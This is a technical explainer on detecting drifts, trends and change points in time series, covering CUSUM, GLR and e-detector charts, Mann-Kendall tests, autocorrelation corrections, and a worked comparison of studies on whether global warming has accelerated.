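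A fixed window that is too short throws away most of the evidence for a slow drift. Suppose the drift has lasted n readings and n is larger than w. The best fit within the window is then roughly a line from the old level at the window's start, and its evidence is

(β²w³/6) × (1.5n/w − 0.5)²

instead of β²n³/6. Setting this equal to ln γ for γ = 1,000 gives these predicted delays:

| Window w | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
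|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75 | 346 |
| 100 | 75 | 463 |
| 50 | 77 | 624 |
| 20 | 103 | 966 |

With a window of 20, the slower drift takes almost as long to detect as the average wait for a false alarm, so an alarm would be nearly worthless. Such a chart may never detect a drift that levels off, because twenty readings at a plateau of 0.5σ provide evidence of 2.5 on average, and waiting longer does not raise that average. The window should therefore be at least as long as the expected delay for the slowest drift that matters.

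*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) presents a method that needs less computation. It estimates the changed level from the last w readings and uses the estimate in an ordinary CUSUM update. Because the sum carries older evidence forward, the window can be much shorter than the detection delay, which cuts computation by at least a factor of ten compared with a window-limited GLR. But the theory behind the short window assumes a lasting step and very large γ. With normal noise, the estimate has a variance of 1/w, which reduces the average evidence per reading from μ²/2 to about (μ² − 1/w)/2. The sum therefore does not tend to rise until the mean has moved by 1/√w. For w = 20 that is 0.22σ, and a drift of 0.001σ per reading takes 224 readings to reach it.

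### Guaranteed false-alarm control with e-detectors

The control limits of all these charts depend on the noise distribution. Extreme readings are a particular problem for a GLR chart because its search includes very short runs. In *Comparison of CUSUM, GLR, GEWMA and RFCuscore in Detecting Mean Shifts*, an ordinary CUSUM outperformed the GLR and the generalized EWMA at every shift size for some heavy-tailed distributions.

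E-detectors guarantee the false-alarm interval with far fewer assumptions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, introduced them, and one version works like this:

1. Choose a factor, calculated from each new reading, that is never negative and averages at most 1 while the series is in control, whatever the earlier readings were.
2. For each possible start time, multiply the factors of all readings since then. After a change the factors tend to exceed 1, and the product grows.
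3. Add up the products for all start times and raise an alarm when the sum reaches γ.

Each reading adds one new product to the sum, with an average value of at most 1, so the average sum at the alarm cannot exceed the average number of readings until then. The sum at the alarm is at least γ, so the average run length is also at least γ. This guarantee doesn't require normal noise or a large γ.

The added delay in detection depends on the version and on the factor. A CUSUM-type e-detector keeps the largest product instead of the sum, and has a guaranteed limit of ln γ on the log scale. For γ = 1,730 and an allowance of 0.25σ, this limit is 7.46, although 4.83 would be enough for normal noise. With the higher limit, false alarms come about every 25,000 readings, much less often than the analyst asked for, and a drift of 0.01 takes about 11 readings longer to detect. The version that adds the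 products causes much less extra delay.

If the size of the change is unknown, the analyst can run several e-detectors and average them. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. With ten equally weighted components, the one that matches the actual change needs an extra ln 10, or about 2.3, of log evidence. At γ = 1,000, this lengthens the delay under a linear drift by about 10%.

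A badly chosen factor can lengthen the delay far more. For example, the monthly survey share has noise of 1.5 percentage points, but a simple factor that uses only the fact that a share lies between 0 and 100% in effect allows for noise of up to 50 points. This makes the drift 33 times smaller in units of σ, and the cube-root law then predicts a delay ten times as long. The analyst can avoid nearly all of this extra delay by monitoring the individual answers instead of the monthly share. A single yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of about 50 points when opinion is evenly divided, so the factor's allowance is about right for it. Averaging about 1,100 such answers a month produces the noise of 1.5 points.

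The guarantee still requires the factor to average at most 1 given the earlier readings. This condition fails if consecutive noise values are correlated and the analyst ignores the correlation.

### The dispute over memory-type charts

Researchers have proposed many other charts that weight past readings in more complicated ways. A double EWMA smooths the data twice and a triple EWMA three times. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared a double EWMA with λ = 0.1 to an ordinary one with λ = 0.05, both with γ = 200. The two charts detected a step about equally fast when it was present from the first reading, but the ordinary EWMA was always faster when the step came later. The paper concluded that the double and triple versions are "not worth the required effort".

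The weights explain the difference. In the double EWMA, the reading from nine observations ago counts almost four times as much as the newest one. This does no harm if all the readings come from after the change. But if the change begins once the chart has been running for a while, the heavily weighted readings are at first the old in-control ones.

*The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) makes a similar case against the GWMA chart, which has an extra parameter that controls how quickly the weights fall. GWMA charts had looked better than EWMA charts partly because this parameter gave them a longer memory. An EWMA with a smaller λ to match did as well or better in most comparisons, and the GWMA's advantage was slight in the rest.

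These comparisons used step shifts, but the double EWMA has no obvious advantage for a slow drift either. In the two charts from the first critique, the readings have average ages of 18 and 19 observations, and the noise in the averages is 0.162σ and 0.160σ. A long, steady drift therefore moves both averages almost equally far relative to their noise.

*Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues, 2026), the most recent proposal aimed at drifts, centres the limits on the previous EWMA value and compares each new reading with them. For independent readings around a fixed level, this makes the chart less sensitive to gradual drifts because the limits follow the drift, although Louw and colleagues write that moving limits make it more sensitive. A reading exceeds the centre by only β/λ on average, however long the drift has lasted.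 With a smoothing weight of λ = 0.2 and a drift of β = 0.01σ per reading, this is 0.05σ, and the average time to an alarm falls only from 350 readings without drift, the interval they chose, to about 346. At β = 0.1σ it is about 160 readings, compared with around 15 for an ordinary EWMA.

Louw and colleagues designed the chart to detect moderate and large drifts in autocorrelated data, where the level wanders even when nothing is wrong. Limits that follow the level make sense for such data because fixed limits would constantly raise false alarms. Their windowed version also ignores further signals for a set number of readings after each alarm, which reduces repeated alarms but cannot make the first one come sooner.

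An analyst reading about a new chart can check whether every chart in the comparison had the same false-alarm interval, whether the change began well after monitoring did, and whether the ordinary EWMA was retuned to match. If not, the reported gain may come from how the charts were compared rather than from the new chart.

### Which chart to use

| Situation | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
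| The likely drift rate is known to within a factor of ten or so | CUSUM or EWMA tuned to the slowest drift that matters | Dates the start poorly, so fit a drift after the alarm |
| The drift rate could be almost anything | Drift GLR or generalized EWMA | Higher limit, so slower than a well-tuned chart for small changes |
| The change may be a step or a drift | GLR for both shapes, or a CUSUM with a Shewhart chart | The combined false-alarm rate |
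| The shape, the rate and the starting time are all known | Cuscore | Restarts delay the ramp if the start is uncertain |
| Thousands of series, or very fast data | Window-limited GLR or window-limited CUSUM | A short window misses slow drifts |
| The noise distribution is unknown and false alarms are costly | E-detector | A crude factor can make detection many times slower |
| Large changes in a series whose normal level wanders | EWMA with moving limits | Nearly blind to slow drifts |

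## Testing a record for trends and change points

The charts so far test for a change after every new reading, which suits a lathe that produces a shaft an hour. An analyst with yearly or quarterly data usually has a finished record of perhaps 15 or 60 values and wants to know whether it contains a trend. For a trend test, the analyst limits the probability of a false alarm, usually to 5%, rather than setting the average interval between false alarms. The examples below use a survey share measured once a year, with a noise standard deviation σ of 1 percentage point.

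### Regression on time

The simplest test fits a straight line by least squares and compares the slope with its standard error. For n yearly values with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error is about √12 × σ/n^(3/2). A slope more than about two standard errors from zero counts as a trend at the 5% level. Very short records need a somewhat stricter limit because the analyst must estimate σ from the data.

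Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, turned this into a planning rule. To keep the risks of a false trend and a missed one both at or below 5%, the true slope must be at least 1.96 + 1.645 ≈ 3.6 standard errors, so the squared trend per year times n³ must be at least 156σ².

Gerrodette applied the method to aerial counts of California sea otters, which had a noise of 13%. Five yearly counts had a 72% chance of revealing growth of 10% a year, and two flights a year raised this to 95%. He also found that, for a population growing by 5% a year, counting every third year instead of every year halved the number of surveys but delayed detection from 7 years to 9, by which time the population would have grown by 55% instead of 41%.

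### The Mann-Kendall test on eight values

The Mann-Kendall test uses only the order of the values. It compares each value with every later one and counts how many pairs rise and how many fall. The survey shares below are invented.

| Year | Share (%) | Later values that are higher | Later values that are lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 49.1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 51.4 | 2 | 2 |
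| 5 | 50.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 52.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 51.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 52.6 | – | – |
| Total | | 23 | 5 |

Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, give the formulas for the remaining steps:

1. The statistic S is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling ones, here 23 − 5 = 18.
2. If the values are independent and come from one distribution, S averages zero and has a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. For n = 8 this is 65.3, so the standard deviation is 8.08. Tied values reduce the variance slightly.
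3. Move S one unit towards zero and divide by the standard deviation: Z = 17/8.08 = 2.10.
4. Compare Z with the standard normal distribution, which is accurate enough from about eight values upwards. The two-sided p-value is 0.035.

Regression gives a slope of 0.34 points a year, with a standard error of 0.12 and a p-value of 0.028. Regression and the Mann-Kendall test usually agree this closely. With normal noise and a long record, the Mann-Kendall test needs only about 2% more years than regression to detect the same trend.

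Errors in the data affect the two tests differently. Suppose someone types the last value as 62.6 instead of 52.6. The regression slope jumps to 1.18 points a year, and its p-value rises to 0.067 because the line now fits the data poorly. The Mann-Kendall result doesn't change, since year 8 was already the highest value.

The Mann-Kendall test doesn't measure how much values differ, so analysts usually report it with the Theil-Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of values. For the 28 pairs here, the median slope is 0.36 points a year with the correct data and 0.43 with the typing error.

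### Splitting a record into segments

A single slope describes a record badly if the trend began or changed partway through. Change-point analysis divides the record into segments, fits each one separately and looks for the best division. More segments always fit better, so the method charges for each one:

1. The cost of a segment is the sum of the squared distances between its values and the fitted line, divided by σ².
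2. Each change between segments adds a fixed penalty.
3. The best division is the one with the lowest total, over all possible numbers and dates of changes.

Fearnhead and Grose (2022), in *cpop*, recommend a penalty of 2 ln n if the noise is roughly normal and independent and the analyst knows σ well. For 60 yearly values, this penalty is 8.2. Positive autocorrelation often requires a larger penalty. Fearnhead and Grose also suggest trying a range of penalties. A change that appears under most of them is better supported than one that appears only under the lowest.

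Most software fits a flat line within each segment. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, warn that such a model can turn a long trend into a sequence of steps. The cost formula predicts the number of steps. Suppose the share rises steadily by 0.2 points a year for 60 years. With K equal flat segments, the slope within the segments adds about 720/K² to the cost. The noise adds about 60 for any K, so the table omits it.

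| Flat segments | Cost of the unfitted slope | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| 2 | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| 4 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| **6** | **20** | **41** | **61** |
| 8 | 11 | 57 | 69 |

The method therefore reports five false steps. Neighbouring ten-year averages differ by 2 points with a standard error of 0.45, so a separate test of each step would find it significant. A longer record does not help, because the method adds another false step about every eleven years. A single sloping line would fit the whole record without any change points and leave no trend in the residuals.

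### Changes in slope

Fitting a sloped line to each segment avoids this problem. Fearnhead and Grose's program fits straight lines that join at the change points, so the slope can change there without a jump in level. It should normally report no change for the steady rise above. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) recommends this approach when the rate of change is more informative than the level.

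The search is harder when the lines must meet. With flat segments, a program can find the best division up to any date and then extend it, because the next segment does not depend on the previous one. With joined lines, each segment starts where the last one ended, so the program has to keep the best fit for every possible value at the join. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) describes an efficient way to do this, which handles 10,000 observations with more than 100 changes in a few minutes.

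Two shortcuts for detecting changes in slope do not work. The first is to take the differences between successive values and use ordinary software for steps, since differencing turns a change in slope into a step. The differences are almost all noise, however. If the slope changes by 0.2 points a year in the middle of a 60-year record, fitting the change to the original data reduces the cost by about 45, but fitting a step to the differences reduces it by only 0.3, far less than the penalty. The second shortcut is to find the best single change, split the record there and repeat. When there are several changes in slope, the best single change often falls between two real ones, as Fearnhead and Grose explain.

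A change in slope is also much harder to detect than a trend. Fitting a change in the middle of the record reduces the squared error by a sixteenth as much as fitting a trend of the same size through the whole record. By the n³ rule, detecting the change takes a record about 2.5 times as long, or longer if the analyst does not know when the change occurred.

Joined lines have the opposite weakness to flat segments, because they turn a real step into a short, steep ramp with a change of slope at each end. If the record could contain either a step or a gradual trend, the analyst should fit both kinds of model and compare their penalised scores. Shi and colleagues do this with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of ln n for each fitted parameter. A difference of 6 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the model with the lower score, if both were equally plausible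 beforehand.

### Does the change exceed a size that matters?

A statistically significant trend may still be too small to matter. In the eight-year example, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.05 to 0.64 points a year, so the total rise over the seven years between the first and last surveys could be from 0.4 to 4.4 points. If only a rise of more than 2 points would matter, we can't tell from this record whether the trend is large enough.

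To test whether a straight-line trend exceeds the largest harmless slope, the analyst can subtract that slope from the estimate before dividing by the standard error. This takes more data than testing for any trend at all. If the true trend is 0.2 points a year and anything up to 0.1 is harmless, the test has to detect the excess of 0.1, which takes 1.6 times as many years as detecting the full 0.2.

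Tests for relevant change do the same without assuming a straight line. Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, tested the null hypothesis that the mean never moves more than a chosen amount, Δ, from its reference level, using a smoothed curve to estimate the largest deviation. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, criticise that test as overcautious in short records, dependent on how much the analyst smooths, and unreliable if the mean jumps.

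Their own test compares the average of the early record with the average of every later stretch above a minimum length. Short stretches can reveal brief departures, and long ones can reveal small, lasting departures. Noise is more likely to cause a false alarm somewhere among the short stretches, so the test sets a higher threshold for each of them. With 60 yearly values and σ = 1, a ten-year average must differ from the reference by at least Δ + 0.75 points, and a twenty-year average by at least Δ + 0.46. The analyst then adds a further margin, found by simulation, to hold the false-alarm rate at 5%.

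Choosing Δ is the hard part. A treaty may set it, as the Paris Agreement does with 1.5 °C, but usually nobody has set a value. Bastian and Dette suggest repeating the test with increasing values of Δ until it no longer detects a relevant change. The largest value that gives a positive result is a lower limit on how far the mean has moved, and repeating the test does not add false alarms. *Change point analysis in non-stationary processes* (2018) also considers duration, and counts a change as relevant only if the deviation in the mean exceeds Δ for long enough.

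### Testing again every year

A fixed-sample test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the analyst runs it once. If she first tests the survey record after ten years and repeats the test every year until year 30, her chance of finding at least one false trend rises to nearly 30%, assuming independent normal noise and a known σ. If she continued to year 90, it would be about 50%. Twenty-one independent tests would give a 66% chance by year 30, but hers share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly.

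The simplest remedy is to test only once, on a date set in advance based on how many years the trend should take to detect. This wastes time if the trend is faster than expected.

An analyst who wants to test every year can raise the limit instead. Dividing the 5% equally among the 21 tests raises the limit on the slope from 1.96 to 3.04 standard errors. This is stricter than necessary because the tests overlap, and a constant limit of about 2.7 is enough. With that limit, she needs a record about 15% longer than for a single test to have a 90% chance of detection in the final test. She can reduce the extra length by setting a very high limit in the early years and a lower one later, since early records rarely contain enough evidence of a slow trend.

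She could also use one of the sequential charts, such as an e-detector, whose thresholds already allow for repeated looks.

Choosing the start of the record after seeing the data has the same effect as repeated testing. An analyst who tries every possible starting year and reports the steepest trend has run dozens of tests. A change-point search also covers every date, but its penalty accounts for the number of dates tested.

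### How autocorrelation produces false trends

All of these error rates assume independent noise. In yearly data, a high value often follows a high value, because whatever raised the series one year partly persists into the next. A few high years near the end of a record then look like a rising trend. The usual model is first-order autoregressive noise, in which each noise value equals φ times the previous one plus a new independent disturbance.

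Yue and colleagues simulated 1,000 trendless series for each combination of φ and record length, using several lengths from 20 to 150. The false-alarm rate of the Mann-Kendall test rose steadily with φ and hardly depended on record length.

Matalas and Sankarasubramanian (2003), in *Effect of persistence on trend detection via regression*, calculated how much autocorrelation increases the variance of a regression slope. In long records, the variance is multiplied by a factor that approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 for φ = 0.5 and 4 for φ = 0.6. They also considered long-memory noise, whose correlations fade so slowly that the series can wander for decades. The table uses their factors for noise in which neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5. The false-alarm rates follow from these factors if the analyst applies the ordinary 5% test with a known σ.

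| Years of data | Variance factor, autoregressive noise | False trends | Variance factor, long-memory noise | False trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 22% | 2.3 | 19% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 24% | 3.4 | 29% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 25% | 5.1 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 26% | 19.8 | 66% |

The two kinds of noise impair the tests about equally in a 25-year record, but the difference becomes large over a century or more.

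### The years needed to detect a trend

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, gave a formula for how long a monitoring programme must run:

n* = [(3.3σ/|ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

- n* is the number of years of monthly data needed for a 90% chance of detecting the trend.
- σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, after removing the seasonal pattern.
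- ω is the trend per year, in the same units as σ.
- φ is the correlation of each month's noise with the previous month's.

The power of 2/3 comes from the standard error of the slope:

1. A slope fitted to T independent values has a standard error of √12 × σ/T^(3/2) per observation.
2. With monthly data, T = 12n, and the slope per year is twelve times the slope per month. The twelves cancel, leaving a standard error of σ/n^(3/2) per year.
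3. Autocorrelation multiplies this by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)).
4. The test reports a trend when the estimated slope exceeds 2 standard errors. For this to happen 90% of the time, the true slope must be 2 + 1.28, or about 3.3, standard errors.
5. Setting ω equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n^(3/2) gives the expression in square brackets. Raising it to the power 2/3 gives n*.

A trend half as fast takes 1.6 times as long to detect. The detection delay in sequential monitoring follows the same 2/3 power law, because in both cases the evidence grows as the cube of time.

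With one value a year, T = n and the √12 in step 1 does not cancel. The constant becomes 3.3 × √12, or 11.4. For σ = 1 point and a trend of 0.2 points a year, the results are:

| Data | Expression in brackets | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly values, independent noise | 3.3/0.2 = 16.5 | 6.5 |
| Yearly values, independent noise | 11.4/0.2 = 57 | 15 |
| Yearly values, φ = 0.6 | 57 × 2 = 114 | 24 |

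An analyst who puts a yearly σ into the monthly formula will therefore expect in six or seven years a result that actually takes 15. The figure of 24 years for φ = 0.6 is slightly too high, because the variance factor of 4 applies to long records. Interpolating in Matalas and Sankarasubramanian's table gives a factor of roughly 3.1 for a 25-year record, which reduces the 24 years to about 22.

The formula also requires φ, which is hard to estimate at the planning stage. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of ozone measurements from Tateno in Japan, for which the formula predicts 13.6 years. If φ is estimated from only two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for that prediction is 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, it is still 11 to 17 years.

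Changes in measurement can lengthen the required record as much as autocorrelation does. If a new instrument or a reworded survey question shifts the level by an unknown amount halfway through the record, the analyst must estimate the shift as well as the trend. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, this lengthens the required record by up to 59%, which would turn the 15 years into 24. Ignoring the shift is worse, because a false jump of 1 point in the middle of a 15-year record adds 0.1 points a year to the fitted slope, half the size of the trend in the example. Using the old and new versions side by side for a while largely solves the problem, because the analyst can measure the shift during the overlap. For records that already contain a suspicious jump, the *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for ozone researchers, advises checking whether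 nearby stations show the same jump. A jump that appears at only one station is more likely to come from that station's equipment.

### Pre-whitening and the Hamed-Rao correction

An analyst who suspects autocorrelation in a record can remove it before the test by pre-whitening. She estimates the correlation between neighbouring values, r, and subtracts r times the previous value from each value. In simulations by Yue and colleagues, this brought the false-alarm rate of the Mann-Kendall test back to about 5% for series without a trend.

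Pre-whitening can destroy most of the test's power when there is a trend, because the trend makes neighbouring values similar and so inflates the estimate of r. Yue and colleagues emphasise that pre-whitening shrinks the trend, to 1 − r times its original slope. With the correct r this is harmless, because the noise shrinks too and the test is then as powerful as the autocorrelation allows. In the 15-year record with independent noise and a trend of 0.2 points a year, the ordinary test has 90% power. The trend raises r from zero to about 0.43 by the large-sample formula, and pre-whitening with that value cuts the power to roughly a third. The estimate would usually be lower in so short a record, so the actual loss is probably smaller, but pre-whitening would still be correcting for autocorrelation that the noise doesn't have.

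Yue and colleagues therefore advise removing the fitted trend before estimating r. The analyst can then use this better estimate to pre-whiten the original series. She should not pre-whiten the detrended series and then add back the full fitted trend, because this reduces the noise but not the trend and makes a chance slope look more significant. With φ = 0.6, the false-alarm rate would be around 43% by the same kind of calculation as in the table, compared with 33% for no correction.

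The Hamed-Rao correction leaves the data alone and increases the variance of S instead. It multiplies the variance by

1 + [2/(n(n − 1)(n − 2))] × Σ (n − k)(n − k − 1)(n − k − 2) rₖ

where rₖ is the correlation between the ranks of values k years apart and the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. Hamed and Rao suggested including only the correlations that are themselves statistically significant. The trend keeps its full size, but the test demands a larger S, so the correction also costs power. If the analyst knew the true correlations, the cost in a long record would be about the same as with pre-whitening. A trend inflates these correlations too, so she should again estimate them after removing it.

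In short records the correction is too weak. Yue and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate was still much higher than 5% with 20 or 50 values. With 150 values it was slightly below 5% for most levels of autocorrelation. One reason is that the correction uses only significant correlations. With 20 values, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so the correction often ignores a real correlation of 0.4. The test may then seem more powerful than pre-whitening, partly because it gives more false alarms.

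Neither method can fully correct for autocorrelation in a short record, because estimates of φ from detrended data tend to be too low. With 24 values and a true φ of 0.6, the typical estimate is only about 0.4. For longer records, *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (Romano and Tirlea, 2024) offers a version of the Mann-Kendall test that does not assume a particular model of autocorrelation. The test divides S by an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for dependence, then compares the result with the same statistic computed on many random reorderings of the data. The false-alarm rate equals the intended level if the values are independent, and approaches it as the record grows if they are dependent, provided the dependence fades quickly enough.

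### Long memory

Long-memory noise violates that condition. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, argue that many climate and river-flow records may contain such noise and that its slow swings are easy to mistake for trends. When they simulated trendless series with realistic amounts of long memory, ordinary regression gave a significant trend about half the time. With somewhat stronger long memory, a test that allowed for autoregressive noise still gave a significant trend about 25% of the time. Pre-whitening also corrects only partly for long memory. Matalas and Sankarasubramanian calculated that, for a century of long-memory noise with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values, it reduced the variance factor from 5.1 to 1.7, which would still leave a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

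Cohn and Lins then applied eight tests to the same northern hemisphere temperature record. The estimated trend varied only from 0.0045 to 0.0053 °C a year, but the p-value ranged from about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ when the test assumed independent noise to 0.07 when it assumed a mixture of long and short memory. They accept that the warming happened but conclude that significance tests may be meaningless for systems whose natural variation is poorly understood.

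Shi and colleagues point out that long memory and unmodelled changes in level or trend produce similar correlations, so apparent long memory may itself be the result of a real change. They fitted both kinds of model to temperatures in central England since 1659 and preferred one with independent noise and a change to faster warming in the late 1980s. They judged such shifts more plausible than long memory. This answers the claim that persistent correlations must be natural noise, but the evidence comes from one regional record, and a comparison of models can only pick the best of those the analyst included.

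More statistical analysis of the same record will seldom settle the dispute. Cohn and Lins themselves cite a study of American rivers whose records were too short to distinguish long memory from ordinary autocorrelation. Evidence from outside the record is more useful, such as a known cause that predicts the trend's size and timing, or a long earlier period that shows whether the series wandered this far by itself. Without such evidence, an analyst can report the estimated trend with a separate confidence interval for each plausible kind of noise, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on which kind is assumed.

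## A worked case: has global warming sped up?

Thermometer records clearly show that the planet has warmed since the 1970s, at first by about 0.2 °C per decade. It is much harder to establish whether warming has sped up, because detecting a change in slope takes a far longer record than detecting a trend of the same size. In 2024 a team of mostly statisticians tested for such a change and could not detect one. In 2026 two other researchers reported finding one with more than 98% confidence, but climate scientists still disagree about whether they actually detected one.

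### The 2024 test

In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues analysed yearly averages from four global temperature records. Three run from 1850 to 2023, and NASA's begins in 1880. They fitted straight-line segments to each record, with a penalty for every extra segment. They modelled the noise as first-order autoregressive and allowed its correlation to differ between segments.

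When the segments had to join, the best fit for each record had a single change point between 1967 and 1973, where the warming rate rose from 0.02–0.04 °C per decade to 0.17–0.20 °C per decade. No record showed a later change, whether or not the segments had to join. But when Beaulieu and colleagues treated the noise as independent, the fit to HadCRUT, a British record, showed additional, false changes, including an apparent surge in 2012.

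They then looked more closely at HadCRUT from 1970 onwards:

1. They fitted a line with one bend, tried almost every possible year for the bend, and divided each change in slope by its standard error.
2. The largest ratio came in 2012. The rate rose from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade, or by 53%, with a standard error of 0.065 °C. The ratio was 1.53.
3. With a date fixed in advance, a ratio of 2.0 would be significant at the 5% level. To allow for the search over dates, they simulated 100,000 series with a constant warming rate and similar noise. The largest ratio exceeded 3.11 in 5% of them.
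4. To reach 3.11, the rate after 2012 would have had to be 0.39 °C per decade, slightly more than double the earlier rate.

### The smallest detectable change

Beaulieu and colleagues repeated the last step for other start dates and for records extended into the future. The table gives the increase in HadCRUT's warming rate that would be needed in each case. A dash means they give no number.

| Faster warming starts in | Record ends in 2024 | 2030 | 2040 |
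|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2008 | 75% | – | 39% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |
| 2015 | 133% | – | – |

In a press release from UC Santa Cruz, Rebecca Killick, one of the team, called such figures a benchmark for later claims. Beaulieu and colleagues also note that the benchmark falls if outside evidence fixes the date of the change. By the numbers above, the increase needed after 2012 would then have been 70% instead of 107%.

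These figures are the smallest *estimated* increases that would be significant, so reliable detection requires a larger true increase. If the true rate after 2012 had been exactly 0.39 °C per decade, noise would have pushed the estimate below the threshold about half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the true rate would have had to be about 0.47 °C per decade, an increase of 150%.

If the warming rate had risen from 0.18 to 0.34 °C per decade, as later analyses of HadCRUT suggest, the expected ratio would have been about 2.5, and the test would have had roughly one chance in four of detecting the rise. Its negative result is therefore only weak evidence against a rise of that size. Beaulieu and colleagues wrote that it would be naive to conclude that no surge had occurred.

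An analyst who reports "no significant change" should also report the smallest change she had a good chance (say, 90%) of detecting. The negative result is fair evidence against changes at least that large, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

### Subtracting El Niño, volcanoes and the sun

Much of the noise in global temperature has known causes. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raises the temperature for a year or so, volcanic eruptions lower it, and the sun's output varies slightly. Scientists measure all three separately from global temperature.

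Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, subtracted the estimated effects of these causes from five records that end in 2024. They worked with monthly data:

1. Fit a smooth curve that follows only slow changes, over spans of about 20 years, and subtract it from the temperatures.
2. Fit what remains to an El Niño index, the amount of volcanic haze and the number of sunspots, each with its own delay in months.
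3. Subtract the fitted effects from the original temperatures.
4. Fit a new smooth curve to the adjusted temperatures and repeat. After four rounds, the adjustments changed by less than 0.01 °C.

They then tested the adjusted data since 1970 in two ways. The first test fitted a quadratic curve, in which the warming rate rises steadily, and allowed for more persistent noise than the usual autoregressive model does. It rejected a constant rate with more than 98% confidence in all five records. The second, the bend test that Beaulieu and colleagues had used, rejected a constant rate with more than 99% confidence in all five. Neither test reached 95% confidence on the unadjusted data.

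The table gives the resulting rates in °C per decade, with standard errors in brackets.

| Record | Date of the bend | Rate since the bend | Rate at the end of the quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | April 2013 | 0.36 (0.03) | 0.27 (0.03) |
| NOAA | February 2013 | 0.36 (0.03) | 0.27 (0.03) |
| HadCRUT | January 2014 | 0.34 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.03) |
| Berkeley | February 2014 | 0.36 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.03) |
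| ERA5 | February 2014 | 0.42 (0.05) | 0.29 (0.04) |

Tests using either model reject a constant warming rate, but the two models give different estimates of the current rate. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that the two cannot both be right. They prefer the model with a bend because its rates are closer to the slopes of straight lines fitted to successive ten-year periods. This is a weak check, since the last of those lines are fitted to the same few years as the segment after the bend.

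The estimated rate since the bend may also be too high, because searching for the sharpest bend favours dates after which noise steepened the slope. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026), which also places a bend near 2014, warns that its intervals treat the chosen date as known. The evidence that warming has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rate of 0.35 °C per decade. Foster told Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, that the essential result is that warming is faster than before, not how fast it now is.

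### Why the second study found a change

Since both studies used the bend test, we can compare its results directly:

| Data | Last year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, four records | 2023 | Not significant |
| Unadjusted, five records | 2024 | Not significant |
| Adjusted, five records | 2022 | 95% confidence in NASA and NOAA only |
| Adjusted, five records | 2024 | Over 99% confidence in all five |

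The extra year of data was not enough to detect an acceleration without the adjustment. When the data were adjusted but the last two years were left out, three of the five records still showed no detectable acceleration. Adding the quadratic model made little difference, because that test also failed to detect an acceleration in the unadjusted data.

Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, a preprint, applied another change-point test to the same adjusted and unadjusted data. For HadCRUT, the adjustment lowered the p-value from 0.29 to 0.004. They estimate that the rate in this record rose from 0.18 to 0.34 °C per decade, and a rough calculation with those rates shows what each difference between the two studies contributed:

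1. Beaulieu and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.10 °C per decade. The later estimate is 0.16 °C, because both the added year and the adjustment altered the slope.
2. With the standard error of 0.065 °C from 2023, a rise of 0.16 °C gives a ratio of 2.5, still below the threshold of about 3.1.
3. Another year of data reduces the standard error by about 9%, which raises the ratio to 2.7.
4. Foster and Rahmstorf's published standard error for HadCRUT suggests that the adjustment reduced the noise by about a quarter. This raises the ratio to 3.6.

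If the warming rate changed eleven years before the end of the record, reducing the noise by a quarter would help detect the change about as much as three more years of data. Halving the noise would help about as much as ten more years.

### How far to trust the subtraction

In the guest commentary *How robust is our accelerometer?* on the website RealClimate, Lenssen (2026) calls the methods generally sound. He mainly objects that the removal of natural variation is imperfect and that the significance tests ignore the uncertainty this adds. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 study, made the same objection in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'*.

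A modest error in the subtraction could change the conclusion. If 0.1 °C of El Niño warmth remained in both 2023 and 2024, it would add about 0.04 °C per decade to the estimated rise. Without that excess, the ratio for HadCRUT would drop from 3.6 to about 2.6, and the change would no longer be significant.

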